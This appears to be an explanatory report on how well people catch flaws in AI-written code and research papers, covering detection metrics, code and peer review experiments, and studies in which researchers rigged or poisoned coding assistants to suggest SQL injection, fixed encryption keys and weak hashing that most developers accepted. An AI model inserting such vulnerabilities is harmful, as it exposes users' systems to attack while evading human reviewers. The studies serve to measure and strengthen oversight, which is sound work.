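# How well people find flaws in AI-generated code and research papers

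## Planted flaws, natural flaws and how detection is measured

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program before it goes into use. Research papers go through a similar check, peer review, in which other scientists read the manuscript and advise on whether to publish it. Both practices developed for work by human authors and are now also used on a great deal of work written by AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The figure is Anthropic's own count of lines going into production, and the company acknowledges gaps in how it attributes them. It also says that human code review has become a bottleneck.

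People are supposed to catch the mistakes in AI-generated code and research papers. Researchers can measure whether they do, but the results vary a good deal depending on which flaws the researchers count and which denominator they use.

### Planted and natural flaws

A *planted flaw* is an error that researchers put into code or text on purpose, so they know what there is to find. For example, an experimenter might insert a *vulnerability* (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) into a coding assistant's suggestions and count how many programmers accept the flawed code. A *natural flaw* is an error that arose while the code or text was being produced, without anyone planting it. If specialists rerun the code behind an AI-written paper and get different numbers from the ones it reports, they have found a natural flaw.

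Experimenters who plant flaws know how many there are, so they can count the ones a reviewer misses. If the material contains 20 flaws and a reviewer reports 12 of them, the reviewer has missed 8. Experimenters can also give every participant the same flaws, which lets them compare professionals with students, or ten minutes of review with an hour, without one group getting easier code.

Planted flaws are less realistic than natural ones because researchers have to decide what an AI mistake looks like. Their choice affects the measured detection rate, which will be high if the errors are crude and low if they are very subtle. Participants in a code review study may also guess that there are flaws to find. Real code has natural flaws too, so if a reviewer reports a genuine bug that the researchers didn't know about, it will be counted as a false alarm unless someone checks.

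Natural flaws come in the real mix of trivial and disastrous, but nobody knows how many there are. The known ones are those that somebody found or that broke something. For example, Anthropic estimated that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That estimate excludes bugs that never caused an incident, and the same reviewer could do much better or much worse on those.

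### Detection rate and false alarm rate

The *detection rate* is the share of known flaws that a reviewer reports. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the reviewer reports as flawed.

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 code changes, of which 20 are flawed and 80 are sound. She flags 12 of the flawed ones and 16 of the sound ones. Her detection rate is 12/20, or 60%. Her false alarm rate is 16/80, or 20%. She raised 28 flags in all and 12 of them were right, which is 43%. (With only 20 flaws, chance alone leaves a lot of room: the 95% interval around that 60% runs from roughly 39% to 78%.)

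Readers need to know what a detection rate is a share of. If ten reviewers each find one of the five flaws in a document, someone could correctly report the detection rate as 20%, the share of flaws the average reviewer found, or as 100%, the share of reviewers who found at least one flaw.

If the two rates stay the same but only 2% of changes have a flaw, then out of 1,000 changes, 20 are flawed and she flags 12 of them, as before. She also flags 20% of the 980 sound changes, which makes 196 false alarms. Only 12 of her 208 flags are right, about 6%. She is as good at spotting flaws as she was, but somebody now has to check about 17 flags to find one real flaw, and people in that position may well stop checking.

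You can learn very little from a detection rate without a false alarm rate, because a reviewer who flags everything detects 100% of flaws. Wixted (2026) illustrates this in *Signal Detection Theory* with a memory test. Someone who is shown 25 faces they have seen before and claims to recognize them all may have a perfect memory or none. Researchers can only tell which by including new faces in the test. Wixted calls testing only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake in the research literature. An experiment in which every piece of code has a flaw makes the same mistake.

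Signal detection theory is the standard way of putting the two rates together. The idea is that each item gives the reviewer some amount of suspicion. Flawed items give more on average, but the amounts are noisy and overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold and flags whatever goes above it. Two things then determine the results: how far apart the flawed and sound items lie, and where the threshold sits. The sensitivity index d' (say "d-prime") measures the distance:

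d' = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the reviewer above, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d' is about 1.1. A d' of zero would mean she flags flawed and sound changes equally often.

The table has her in the first row, with two invented colleagues who have practically the same d' and different thresholds.

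| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags that are right if 20% of changes are flawed | Flags that are right if 2% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 60% | 20% | 43% | 6% |
| Quick to flag | 80% | 40% | 33% | 4% |
| Slow to flag | 29% | 5% | 59% | 11% |

The second and third reviewers are equally good at telling flawed work from sound work. The second has a detection rate nearly three times as high only because that reviewer is more willing to call work flawed.

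Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for people who check AI outputs. The formula gives no finite score when a reviewer finds every flaw or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. The usual fix, which Wixted describes, is to shift the count by half an item, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 19.5 out of 20. In small experiments this adjustment can matter. The formula also assumes that reviewers' suspicion has the same bell-shaped spread for flawed and sound items, which is often not true in real data.

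d' can also mislead on its own. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models rather than people as overseers, illustrates its measures with a detection rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 58%. These rates give a d' of about 2.1, almost twice that of the reviewer above, yet an overseer with these rates rejects more than half of all sound work. It is therefore better to look at both rates whenever a study gives them. The paper also counts "right-reason" hits, in which the overseer rejects a bad item and correctly identifies what is wrong with it. This seems important for code, because a reviewer could reject a change over its variable names without finding its security hole.

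### When flaws are rare, people flag less

The reviewer's two rates probably change when flaws become rare, although the 2% calculation assumed they stay the same. The evidence comes from visual search, where people look for weapons in images of baggage or tumours in scans. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%.

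*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their threshold by a lot, while d' hardly changed. This moved them from the first row of the table towards the third. Neither professional expertise nor time limits significantly changed the size of the shift, but the "short" limits were under six seconds, much less time than reading code takes.

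If code review works the same way, an experiment in which half the changes contain a planted flaw would overstate how well reviewers find flaws in their everyday work.

Findings from X-ray images may not apply to programs, and Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with dramatic results were over-represented in their pool. The shift was also larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, and code reviewers seldom get feedback that quickly.

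### Estimating a total that nobody knows

With natural flaws there is no answer key, but two independent reviewers can supply a rough substitute. Say one finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 4 of the first one's 10, which suggests that she finds about 40% of what is there. If her 8 flaws are 40% of the total, the total is 20:

10 × 8 / 4 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 different flaws, so they missed about 6. Biologists devised this method to count animals they could not see all at once. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) reports that Petersen used it for fish in 1896 and Lincoln for waterfowl in 1930. It also warns about the extremes. If both reviewers find exactly the same flaws, the formula implies that none remain, and if they have none in common, it gives infinity. Chapman's correction adds one to each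 count and subtracts one at the end, which avoids dividing by zero. Here it gives 11 × 9 / 5 − 1, or about 19 flaws in total.

The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If the code held another 30 flaws too obscure for either reviewer to see, the counts would still be 10, 8 and 4, and the estimate would still be 20. The method also underestimates the total in less extreme cases, because both reviewers tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, and the overlap makes their search look more thorough than it was.

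*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) measured this by simulating inspections of documents with 30 defects each. With two capable inspectors and only easy defects, the median error of Chapman's estimate was zero. When 20 of the 30 defects were very hard to find, the estimate was 53% too low, which is a problem because the hard flaws are the ones a project manager would most want to know about.

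Reviewers who think alike cause a similar error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compared six AI reviewers on astrophysics papers with planted errors. The reviewers had similar overall detection rates but caught visibly different sets of errors. However, two quite different systems that shared a structured prompt agreed moderately well (correlation of 0.48). Two people using the same checklist might also find many of the same flaws, and that overlap would make the code look cleaner than it is.

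False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate. If two of the first reviewer's 10 findings and one of the second's 8 aren't real flaws, and none of those was among the shared four, the estimate becomes 8 × 7 / 4 = 14 rather than 20. So someone has to verify the findings before calculating the estimate.

Reviewers of papers raise points that are partly matters of opinion. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) applied a method related to the overlap method to peer reviews. The reviewers of a paper raised 27 distinct issues between them, and 81% of these were each raised by just one reviewer. The study estimated that reviewers could raise about 90 issues with a typical paper, of which a single reviewer raises about 6%. That 6% is not the share of flaws a reviewer finds, because some issues may be matters of taste and the 90 don't include flaws that no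 reviewer of this sort would ever raise.

Capture-recapture estimates of the number of flaws are easiest to check with planted flaws, because the true total is known. Walia and Carver (2008) argued in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* that testing on planted flaws was not enough, so they used natural defects in requirements documents from a student project course.

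### Four tasks that studies mix up

When programmers write code with an AI assistant, they are trying to get the program to run, and nobody has told them that the suggested lines might be flawed. Researchers usually measure whether programmers noticed a flaw by checking whether it remains in the finished code. If it does, the programmer may have looked and missed it, or may never have looked.

Finding a flaw when asked to review is a different task from noticing one while writing, because a reviewer's whole job is to look for flaws. A good review result is weak evidence of how alert the same person would be while writing.

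Judging a whole paper differs from finding flaws in it, because the score or verdict depends on novelty, clarity and taste as well as soundness. A referee can spot an error and still recommend acceptance, or reject a sound paper for being dull. In *blind review*, the reviewers do not know who or what wrote the paper. An *expert audit* is a close examination by specialists outside ordinary peer review, often with access to the code and logs. In a *shadow evaluation*, an AI agent works on the question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. Acceptance in blind review is very different from an expert audit that finds no flaws, though both may be reported as "the paper passed".

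Detecting that a text is AI-written is different from detecting flaws in it, but the two are easy to confuse because they use the same statistics. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) reports hits and false alarms, but a hit there means correctly identifying an AI. Flagging a flawless AI-written proof would be a hit in AI detection but a false alarm in flaw detection.

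### Measuring expertise, time and trust

Most measures of expertise are indirect, such as years of experience, job title, stage of study or self-ratings. A short test beforehand is better if it covers the knowledge the task requires. Someone who has built websites for ten years may be close to a novice in cryptography, and a distinguished biologist may be unable to tell whether the statistics in a biology paper are sound. Experts might also find more flaws just because they flag more passages as flawed, which is another reason to measure the false alarm rate.

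Experimenters can set a time limit or record how long people take. Recorded times are hard to interpret because careful and confused people both take longer, and people spend longer on code that already looks suspicious. Randomly assigning different time limits avoids this problem. Times taken from workplace records may also include breaks.

Trust is the hardest of the three to measure. Questionnaires measure *stated* trust, which is how far people say they trust a tool. Behaviour is what they do with its output, such as accepting, editing, testing or discarding it. A programmer with a deadline may call an assistant unreliable and still accept its code unread, while a colleague who claims to trust it completely may run every test. *Overtrust* means relying on AI output more than its accuracy warrants. Stated trust isn't enough to establish it; the evidence has to come from behaviour or from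 confidence that exceeds correctness. For example, someone who is 90% sure of each of ten verdicts and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes appropriate reliance as stepping in when the output is wrong and trusting the system when it works well. Measuring this again takes two rates, how often people accept flawed output and how often they reject sound output, because a person who rejects everything never accepts a flaw. Even with both rates, accepting a flawed change does not prove overtrust, since the reviewer may have read it with suspicion but lacked the knowledge to see the problem. To separate overtrust from lack of knowledge, an experimenter can show the same flawed code to two groups, tell one that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did, and compare how often each group accepts it.

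## How well people find errors planted in human-written code and papers

To interpret detection rates for AI output, you need to know how well people find errors in code and papers that other people wrote, because a programmer who misses a vulnerability in AI-written code might have missed it in a colleague's code too. Researchers were measuring this long before AI assistants existed. They found that reviewers miss many errors, and that how many they miss depends heavily on what they are asked to look for.

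### A security review of a web application

In 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application for security problems by reading its code. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. One type was SQL injection, where an attacker types part of a database command into an input field and the program runs it. The other two were cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, and cross-site request forgery, where a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend.

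None of the 30 developers found all seven. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate or effective, though with so few people the researchers could easily have missed a modest advantage.

Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. This may be because reviewers differ mainly in how readily they flag things, like the quick and slow flaggers in the previous section. If so, a company that hired the developers who found the most vulnerabilities would also get the most false alarms.

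### Familiar and unfamiliar flaws

Years of experience may matter less than whether a reviewer has seen the particular flaw before. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them working software developers, to review a Java code change of about 140 lines that managed employees' vacation days. The researchers said they wanted to improve code review and did not mention security.

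Each participant was randomly given a version of the program with one of two vulnerabilities. One version put user input directly into a database query, a classic SQL injection vulnerability. The other let employees buy extra vacation days without checking that the number was positive, so an employee who entered minus five days would be owed money.

Both flaws come from a failure to check the input, but 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection and only 14 of 66 (21%) found the vacation flaw. (The paper's text gives 18% for the vacation flaw, which doesn't match its counts.) Reviewers were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection. Braz and colleagues write that developers were seven times more likely to find it, but that is the ratio of the odds, 52:28 against 14:52.

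The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let them look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, and 7 of the 52 who had missed the vacation flaw found that. In total, 60 of the 146 participants never found the vulnerability in their code.

The participants' explanations fit these numbers. Most of those who found the SQL injection on the second look said they had needed a reminder to think about security; they knew what SQL injection was but hadn't been looking for it. A reminder is less useful to someone who doesn't recognise the flaw. Eight people who missed the vacation flaw, for example, mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

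Years of professional programming made no significant difference here either. People did better if they reviewed code more often or if they said they consider vulnerabilities when they write code.

### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

Everyone who reviewed the code a second time in that experiment had received the warning, so some of the 20 extra finds may have come from just rereading it. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Less is More* by randomly assigning 150 participants different instructions before they started.

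The 160-line code change registered new users of a web service and contained two planted vulnerabilities. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's sensitive data to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old hashing algorithm that attackers can break quickly. Two security engineers tried the task beforehand and found both vulnerabilities.

Of the 33 participants who received no special instructions, 1 found the logging flaw and 7 found the MD5 flaw. Of the 41 asked to focus on security, 19 found the logging flaw and 25 found the MD5 flaw. Each reviewer had two flaws to find, so the detection rate was 12% (8 of 66) without the instruction and 54% (44 of 82) with it. The paper's headline claim that the instruction made detection eight times more likely refers to odds. The detection rate was more than four times higher, which is still a large effect for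 a short instruction.

The experiment did not measure false alarms, so some of the improvement could have come from reviewers flagging more problems overall, whether real or not. That probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because reviewers had to identify the specific flaw to get credit.

The group without instructions is probably closer to everyday review. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers what they focus on during code review, only 9 mentioned security. Once the survey brought up security, 111 said they always consider it. If they always did, a reminder should have made little difference in the experiment.

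Another 76 participants received the security instruction and a checklist. Of these, 35 got a 22-item list that the researchers adapted from a widely used security guide, and 41 got a seven-item list with only the points relevant to this code. Both lists had items that pointed to the planted flaws. The two groups together had a detection rate of 55%, compared with 54% for participants who received only the instruction.

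This is surprising, since the short list nearly gave away the answer. The participants' comments suggest that a reminder to check the hashing algorithm doesn't help a reviewer who thinks MD5 is fine. One participant had looked at the algorithm and judged it a good choice.

However, the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. With the short list, 28 of 41 people found the MD5 flaw, compared with 25 of 41 with the instruction alone, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% interval from about −13 to +28).

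People who spent longer on the review found the logging flaw more often, and people who reported longer interruptions found it less often. Neither was significantly associated with finding the MD5 flaw. This may be because finding the logging flaw takes patient reading of the error-handling code, while finding the MD5 flaw depends on already knowing about MD5. The researchers did not assign review times at random, so the extra time may not be why people found the logging flaw more often.

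### Reviewing code that an AI has already reviewed

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an automated review affects the person who reviews the code next. A checklist only lists the kinds of problems to look for, while an automated review also points to particular lines.

Researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. Most of the issues were problems that make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were functional bugs. In a third of the reviews, the developer started from scratch. In another third, the developer started with a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, extend or delete. In the remaining third, the developer started with a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers had written but presented as automatically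 generated.

Developers who started from scratch found a median of 50% of the planted issues. Those who started with the GPT-4 review also reached a median of 50%, but the review already contained 42% on average, so they found very few more themselves.

If a developer alone finds 50% of the issues, GPT-4 finds 42%, and the two searches are independent, together they would miss 29% (0.50 × 0.58) and find 71%. Real searches overlap more than independent ones would, but the combination should still have found more than 50%.

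Developers who reviewed the code from scratch commented on 484 different lines in total. Those given GPT-4's review commented on 371, mostly near places GPT-4 had already flagged. This second group reported more issues per review, 11.8 on average against 7.7, but the extra issues were mostly minor. GPT-4 had missed some serious bugs, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

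This looks like overtrust in how much of the code the tool had covered. Another possible explanation is that the developers had less time for everything else because they had to read and check GPT-4's comments. The automated review didn't save time overall or make the developers more confident. Even those who received the complete list took about as long as those who started with nothing.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own. The experiment didn't test this, but the delay would at least keep the human's search for errors separate from the tool's.

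GPT-4, now an old model, did much worse on real code changes. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, a 2026 paper, compared it with human reviewers on 240 proposed changes.

 

The human reviewers had suggested improvements in 739 comments. The paper reports that GPT-4 spotted only 10% of the issues they raised, while recommending about 2.4 times as many changes as they did. This measure gives GPT-4 no credit for real problems that the reviewers missed. Still, the gap between 42% and 10% suggests that issues planted in small, self-contained programs may be easier to find than those that come up in real projects.

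### Errors planted in a medical paper

Peer reviewers do no better than code reviewers. In a 1998 experiment, researchers at a general medical journal inserted eight errors into a paper about to be published and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 responded. The median reviewer found two errors, 16% found none, and nobody found more than five. Removing the authors' names from some reviewers' copies did not improve their reviews.

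Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper. If three reviewers each found a random quarter of the errors, together they would find about 58%. Real reviewers would find less than that between them because their findings would overlap more.

The reviewers may also have noticed more errors than they reported, since someone who has found two serious errors and decided to recommend rejection has little reason to write down the other six. But this can't explain every miss. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended acceptance.

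### How often reviewers' criticisms are right

Counting planted errors measures only part of a review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The work took 469 hours, or nearly ten minutes per criticism.

For each criticism, a scientist with matching expertise judged whether it was correct. If it was, they judged whether it mattered, and if it mattered at least a little, whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a composite of these three judgments, the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%, and an AI reviewer running on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%.

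Even a correct criticism loses credit if it is trivial or poorly supported, so the 48.2% does not mean that half of the human criticisms were wrong. The top-rated humans beat the AI reviewers on correctness alone, but the AI reviewers scored higher overall because their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

The AI reviewers' instructions also gave them an advantage that has little to do with judgement. Kim and colleagues told them to make at most five criticisms and to support each with quotations. The AI reviewers averaged 4.2 criticisms per review, while the human reviewers, who were writing ordinary journal reports without these instructions, averaged 8.8. Humans would probably score higher too if they had to choose their five best points and support them with quotations.

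However, the 48.2% is for the best of up to three human reviewers per paper. All three AI systems in the study did better than the lowest-rated human on every measure, including correctness.

The flaws in these 82 papers occurred naturally, so the study gives no detection rate. The low overlap between reviewers suggests that each misses a lot. A second human raised only 25.8% of the points the first had raised, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. AI reviewers overlapped with one another much more than humans did, so a second AI reviewer would probably add less than a second person.

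### AI reviewers on planted errors

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose AI models and two commercial AI reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, the commercial tool Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. In one case he removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their pre-registration (a public record of the planned analysis). Without these, readers can't tell whether the authors tried several analyses and published the one that worked.

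Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about this. He may be right, but he didn't test any human reviewers. Omissions seem hard for people to find too, since there is no suspicious sentence to notice and the reviewer has to remember what should be there.

The ranking of the systems partly reflects how many comments they made. GPT-5.5 caught about one planted error for every seven of its 512 comments on the ten papers, while Reviewer3 caught about one for every four of its 125. Litvak did not check whether the remaining comments were right. Someone using GPT-5.5 would have about 50 comments per paper to go through.

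Xi and colleagues used AI models to insert errors into machine-learning papers, producing 713 combinations of paper and error. Each error was meant to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. GPT-5, the best of the five models they tested, located 39.1% of the errors when limited to naming ten suspicious passages and 19.2% when limited to three.

They also cite an earlier test by Liu and Shah, in which GPT-4 did poorly at finding planted flaws when asked to review a paper but did better when asked specifically to look for errors. The security experiment showed much the same pattern. Journals might get reviewers to find more errors by asking them specifically to look for them, although a result from GPT-4 is weak evidence about people.

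### The results side by side

| Experiment | Who reviewed | Result | What the result is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application, 2013 | 30 developers | None found all seven vulnerabilities | Reviewers |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | 146 participants, first review | 65% for SQL injection, 21% for the vacation flaw | Reviewers who received that flaw |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022, no instruction | 33 participants | 12% | 66 chances to find a flaw |
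| Same experiment, security instruction | 41 participants | 54% | 82 chances to find a flaw |
| Same experiment, instruction and checklist | 76 participants | 55% | 152 chances to find a flaw |
| Tufano and colleagues, from scratch | Developers, 24 reviews | Median 50% | Planted issues in the program |
| Same experiment, with a GPT-4 review | Developers, 24 reviews | Median 50% | Planted issues in the program |
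| Medical journal, 1998 | 221 peer reviewers | Median 25% | Eight planted errors |
| Kim and colleagues | Top-rated human reviewer of each paper | 48.2% | Composite score for the criticisms made |
| *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* | GPT-4 | 10% | Issues that human reviewers raised |
| Litvak | 11 AI systems and settings | 30% to 71% | 100 planted errors |
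| Xi and colleagues | Five AI models, ten guesses each | 20% to 39% | 713 planted errors |

In the table's third column, the 48.2% measures the quality of criticisms and the 10% measures agreement with human reviewers. The column therefore doesn't show that code reviewers find about half of all flaws and peer reviewers a quarter.

Even the rows based on counts of planted flaws differ in how hard the flaws were to find, and the researchers chose the difficulty. The models found practically all of Litvak's first set of errors, so he made harder ones. Tufano and colleagues avoided bugs that would crash the program. Braz and colleagues adjusted their code after trial runs.

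The reviewers' tasks differed too. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment could run the programs and their tests, while the participants in the 2022 security experiment read 160 lines of code in a web browser and had to assume that the tests passed. Medical reviewers had to read a whole paper and judge much more than its errors.

The participants were also a selected group. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 357 didn't finish it, and nearly half of the medical journal's potential reviewers didn't respond. If the less careful people dropped out, the detection rates are too high. But the remaining participants had no product of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they are at work.

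Comparisons within a single experiment are much safer, because the researchers randomly gave different instructions to people who reviewed the same code. The clearest example is the jump from 12% among reviewers without instructions to 54% among those who knew to look for security problems. Anyone comparing these results with a study of AI-written code therefore has to check what its participants knew. A group that found 30% of the vulnerabilities would have done better than the first group of reviewers but worse than the second.

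## Experiments with flaws planted in AI-suggested code

Several teams have tested how well people notice flaws in AI-written code by rigging coding assistants to suggest a known vulnerability and checking whether programmers kept it. Most of the participants were writing a program rather than reviewing one, and didn't know that the suggestions might be flawed.

### Recognising a vulnerable snippet

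*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) starts with an easier question, whether programmers recognise vulnerable code when asked to find it. Its online survey had 238 participants. About 90% were students, but 83% had done some paid programming. Each participant saw two short pieces of code and had to pick out the vulnerable lines. One piece managed a secret key insecurely, and the other misused AES, a standard encryption algorithm.

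More people found the key flaw (98, or 41.2%) than the AES flaw (44, or 18.5%), and 20 (8.4%) found both. The remaining 116 (49%) found neither, even though they were told in the question that something was wrong.

Twenty people found both flaws. About 18 would have done so if finding one were unrelated to finding the other (41.2% × 18.5% = 7.6%). Two questions are a crude test, but the result suggests that knowing about one kind of flaw helps little in finding another.

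A security background didn't help much either. Most participants (81.5%) reported some experience in computer security, but this correlated only weakly with their quiz scores (rho = 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match between the two rankings). People who reported a security background were also more willing to trust AI-generated code. Oh and colleagues think they were confident that they could spot and fix any problems, though the quiz scores provide little support for that confidence.

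### Professionals using a rigged assistant

The same researchers then watched 30 professional developers at work. The developers came from three companies and had been programming for ten years on average. Ten had a completion tool, which suggests the next bit of code as the developer types. Another ten had a generation tool, which writes code from a description in English. The last ten had no AI tool but could search the web.

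Every participant did three short tasks. The first was to encrypt social security numbers. Both tools suggested a fixed key written into the program, which would let anyone who can read the program decrypt the data. They also suggested ECB, a weak encryption mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext. The second task was to fetch student records from a database, and the suggested code allowed SQL injection. The third was to look up a website's address by running a system command, and the suggested code could let an attacker run their own commands.

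The table shows how many developers had each vulnerability in their finished code. The number in brackets is how many of them took the vulnerability from the tool's suggestion; the rest introduced it themselves.

| Vulnerability | No AI tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) |
| Weak encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) |
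| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) |
| Command injection | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) |

(One developer without a tool didn't complete the encryption task.)

Nine out of ten developers in the generation group wrote a vulnerable database query, but so did nine out of ten developers without any tool. The planted suggestion seems to have replaced a mistake that most of the generation group would have made anyway.

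Eight of ten developers with the generation tool used the weak encryption mode, compared with one of nine without a tool. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.006, Fisher's exact test). The difference for command injection, seven developers against two, is less certain (p ≈ 0.07).

However, greater care doesn't explain why the developers without a tool wrote safer code. Four of them started from the same web page, which happened to use a secure encryption mode. Eight avoided command injection because the function they chose is safe by default, and they never considered the dangerous setting. The one who avoided SQL injection did so by accident while fixing errors.

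The completion group's numbers are also hard to interpret as a measure of detection. Five of these developers pasted code from the web. The tool made no suggestion when they pasted a complete snippet, so some of them probably never saw the planted flaws.

The developers with the generation tool mostly typed a short request, skimmed the code and checked that it ran. Four of the ten weren't confident that they understood the code, but all ten rated the system command task "very easy".

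Across all three groups, the developers were most confident about their database code, because they used databases at work. They also did worst on it overall, with 26 of the 30 writing a vulnerable query. A vulnerable query that returns the right student records looks fine to someone who isn't thinking about an attacker.

The survey answers about trust would have been poor predictors of the lab results. About 51% of respondents said they trusted completion tools "always" or "often", and only 12% said so of generation tools. In the lab, developers took the planted flaw from the generation tool 33 times out of 40, and from the completion tool 13 times out of 40. The survey and the lab study had different participants, but people still seem able to distrust a kind of tool and copy its code anyway.

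### What the security specialists did

Twelve of the 30 developers worked mainly in cybersecurity, four in each group. With the generation tool, these specialists left a vulnerability in 12 of 16 possible places, and the other developers in 22 of 24. With the completion tool, the specialists did worse than the others, leaving vulnerabilities in 13 of 16 places compared with 11 of 24. These results show no clear advantage for specialists, but only eight of them used a tool, which is too few to conclude that specialists do worse. Years of programming experience did not correlate significantly with accepting the planted code in any task.

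One specialist, who had one year of programming experience, did resist the generation tool's suggestions. This developer protected the database query, filtered dangerous characters out of the system command, and kept asking the tool for safer code. The developer also tried to replace the fixed encryption key with a random one, but hit errors, ran short of time and accepted the tool's key.

Another specialist rejected the tool's code in two of the three tasks, but did so because of doubts that it would work. The most cautious of the non-specialists wrote her own code for the system command without consulting the tool. She explained that once she started with its suggestion, she stopped thinking about other solutions.

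Interviews afterwards showed that most of the specialists knew about the security issues in the tasks, and some had guessed that the study was about security. They said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. Many also knew little about cryptography, which may be why none of the eight with a tool used a secure key. "Security specialist" is a broad label, and they may have been experts in other areas.

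In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with 21 participants, mostly graduate students with formal security training. The researchers planted vulnerabilities in the code participants received from ChatGPT, and 17 of the 21 submitted vulnerable code.

The other four participants didn't clearly detect the flaw either. Only one of them reported anything odd, and that person blamed text left on the clipboard by a previous participant. Under the stricter measure from the first section, which counts a hit only if the person gives the right reason, nobody in this study had a hit.

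Programming expertise again had no significant relationship with missed vulnerabilities (r = −0.14). People who had more often considered that AI output might be malicious missed fewer vulnerabilities (r = −0.44, p = 0.04). But the researchers looked at nine such factors, and nine independent tests have about a 37% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck.

### Warning developers about a suggestion

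One remedy is to tell developers that a suggestion is insecure. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) tried this in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, with 76 freelance developers who had to write code to store passwords. In three of the four conditions, developers had a ChatGPT-like assistant manipulated to suggest MD5, the outdated algorithm from the code review experiment in the previous section. The researchers tested security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and official password-storage guidelines from OWASP (a software security organisation) and NIST (the US standards agency).

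All three measures made the developers more aware of security. But 32% of those notified about the insecure suggestion accepted weak code. They believed it was secure, and many were confident in their choice.

The 32% shows that a warning can fail with developers who have received it. Some of them may think MD5 is fine, which is also why the checklists in the previous section failed. To measure how much the warnings helped, we would also need to know how many developers accept the same suggestion without one.

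This is one of the more likely cases of overtrust, since the developers were more confident than they were correct. Still, some of them may have trusted their own outdated knowledge of MD5 more than they trusted the assistant.

Developers also might not have stored the passwords securely even if the assistant hadn't misled them. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) describes a study from before ChatGPT in which every computer science student who had no security instruction stored the passwords as plain text, which is even less secure than using MD5.

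Yardim and colleagues gave a similar password task to 80 freelancers, who could use ordinary AI assistants with no planted flaw. Those explicitly told to store the passwords securely wrote significantly more secure code, and telling them to use AI as well did not weaken the effect. A direct request for security seems to work with AI assistance too, perhaps because developers can pass it on to the assistant, whereas after a warning about one suggestion they have to find a better alternative themselves.

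### Paid reviewers and an AI critic

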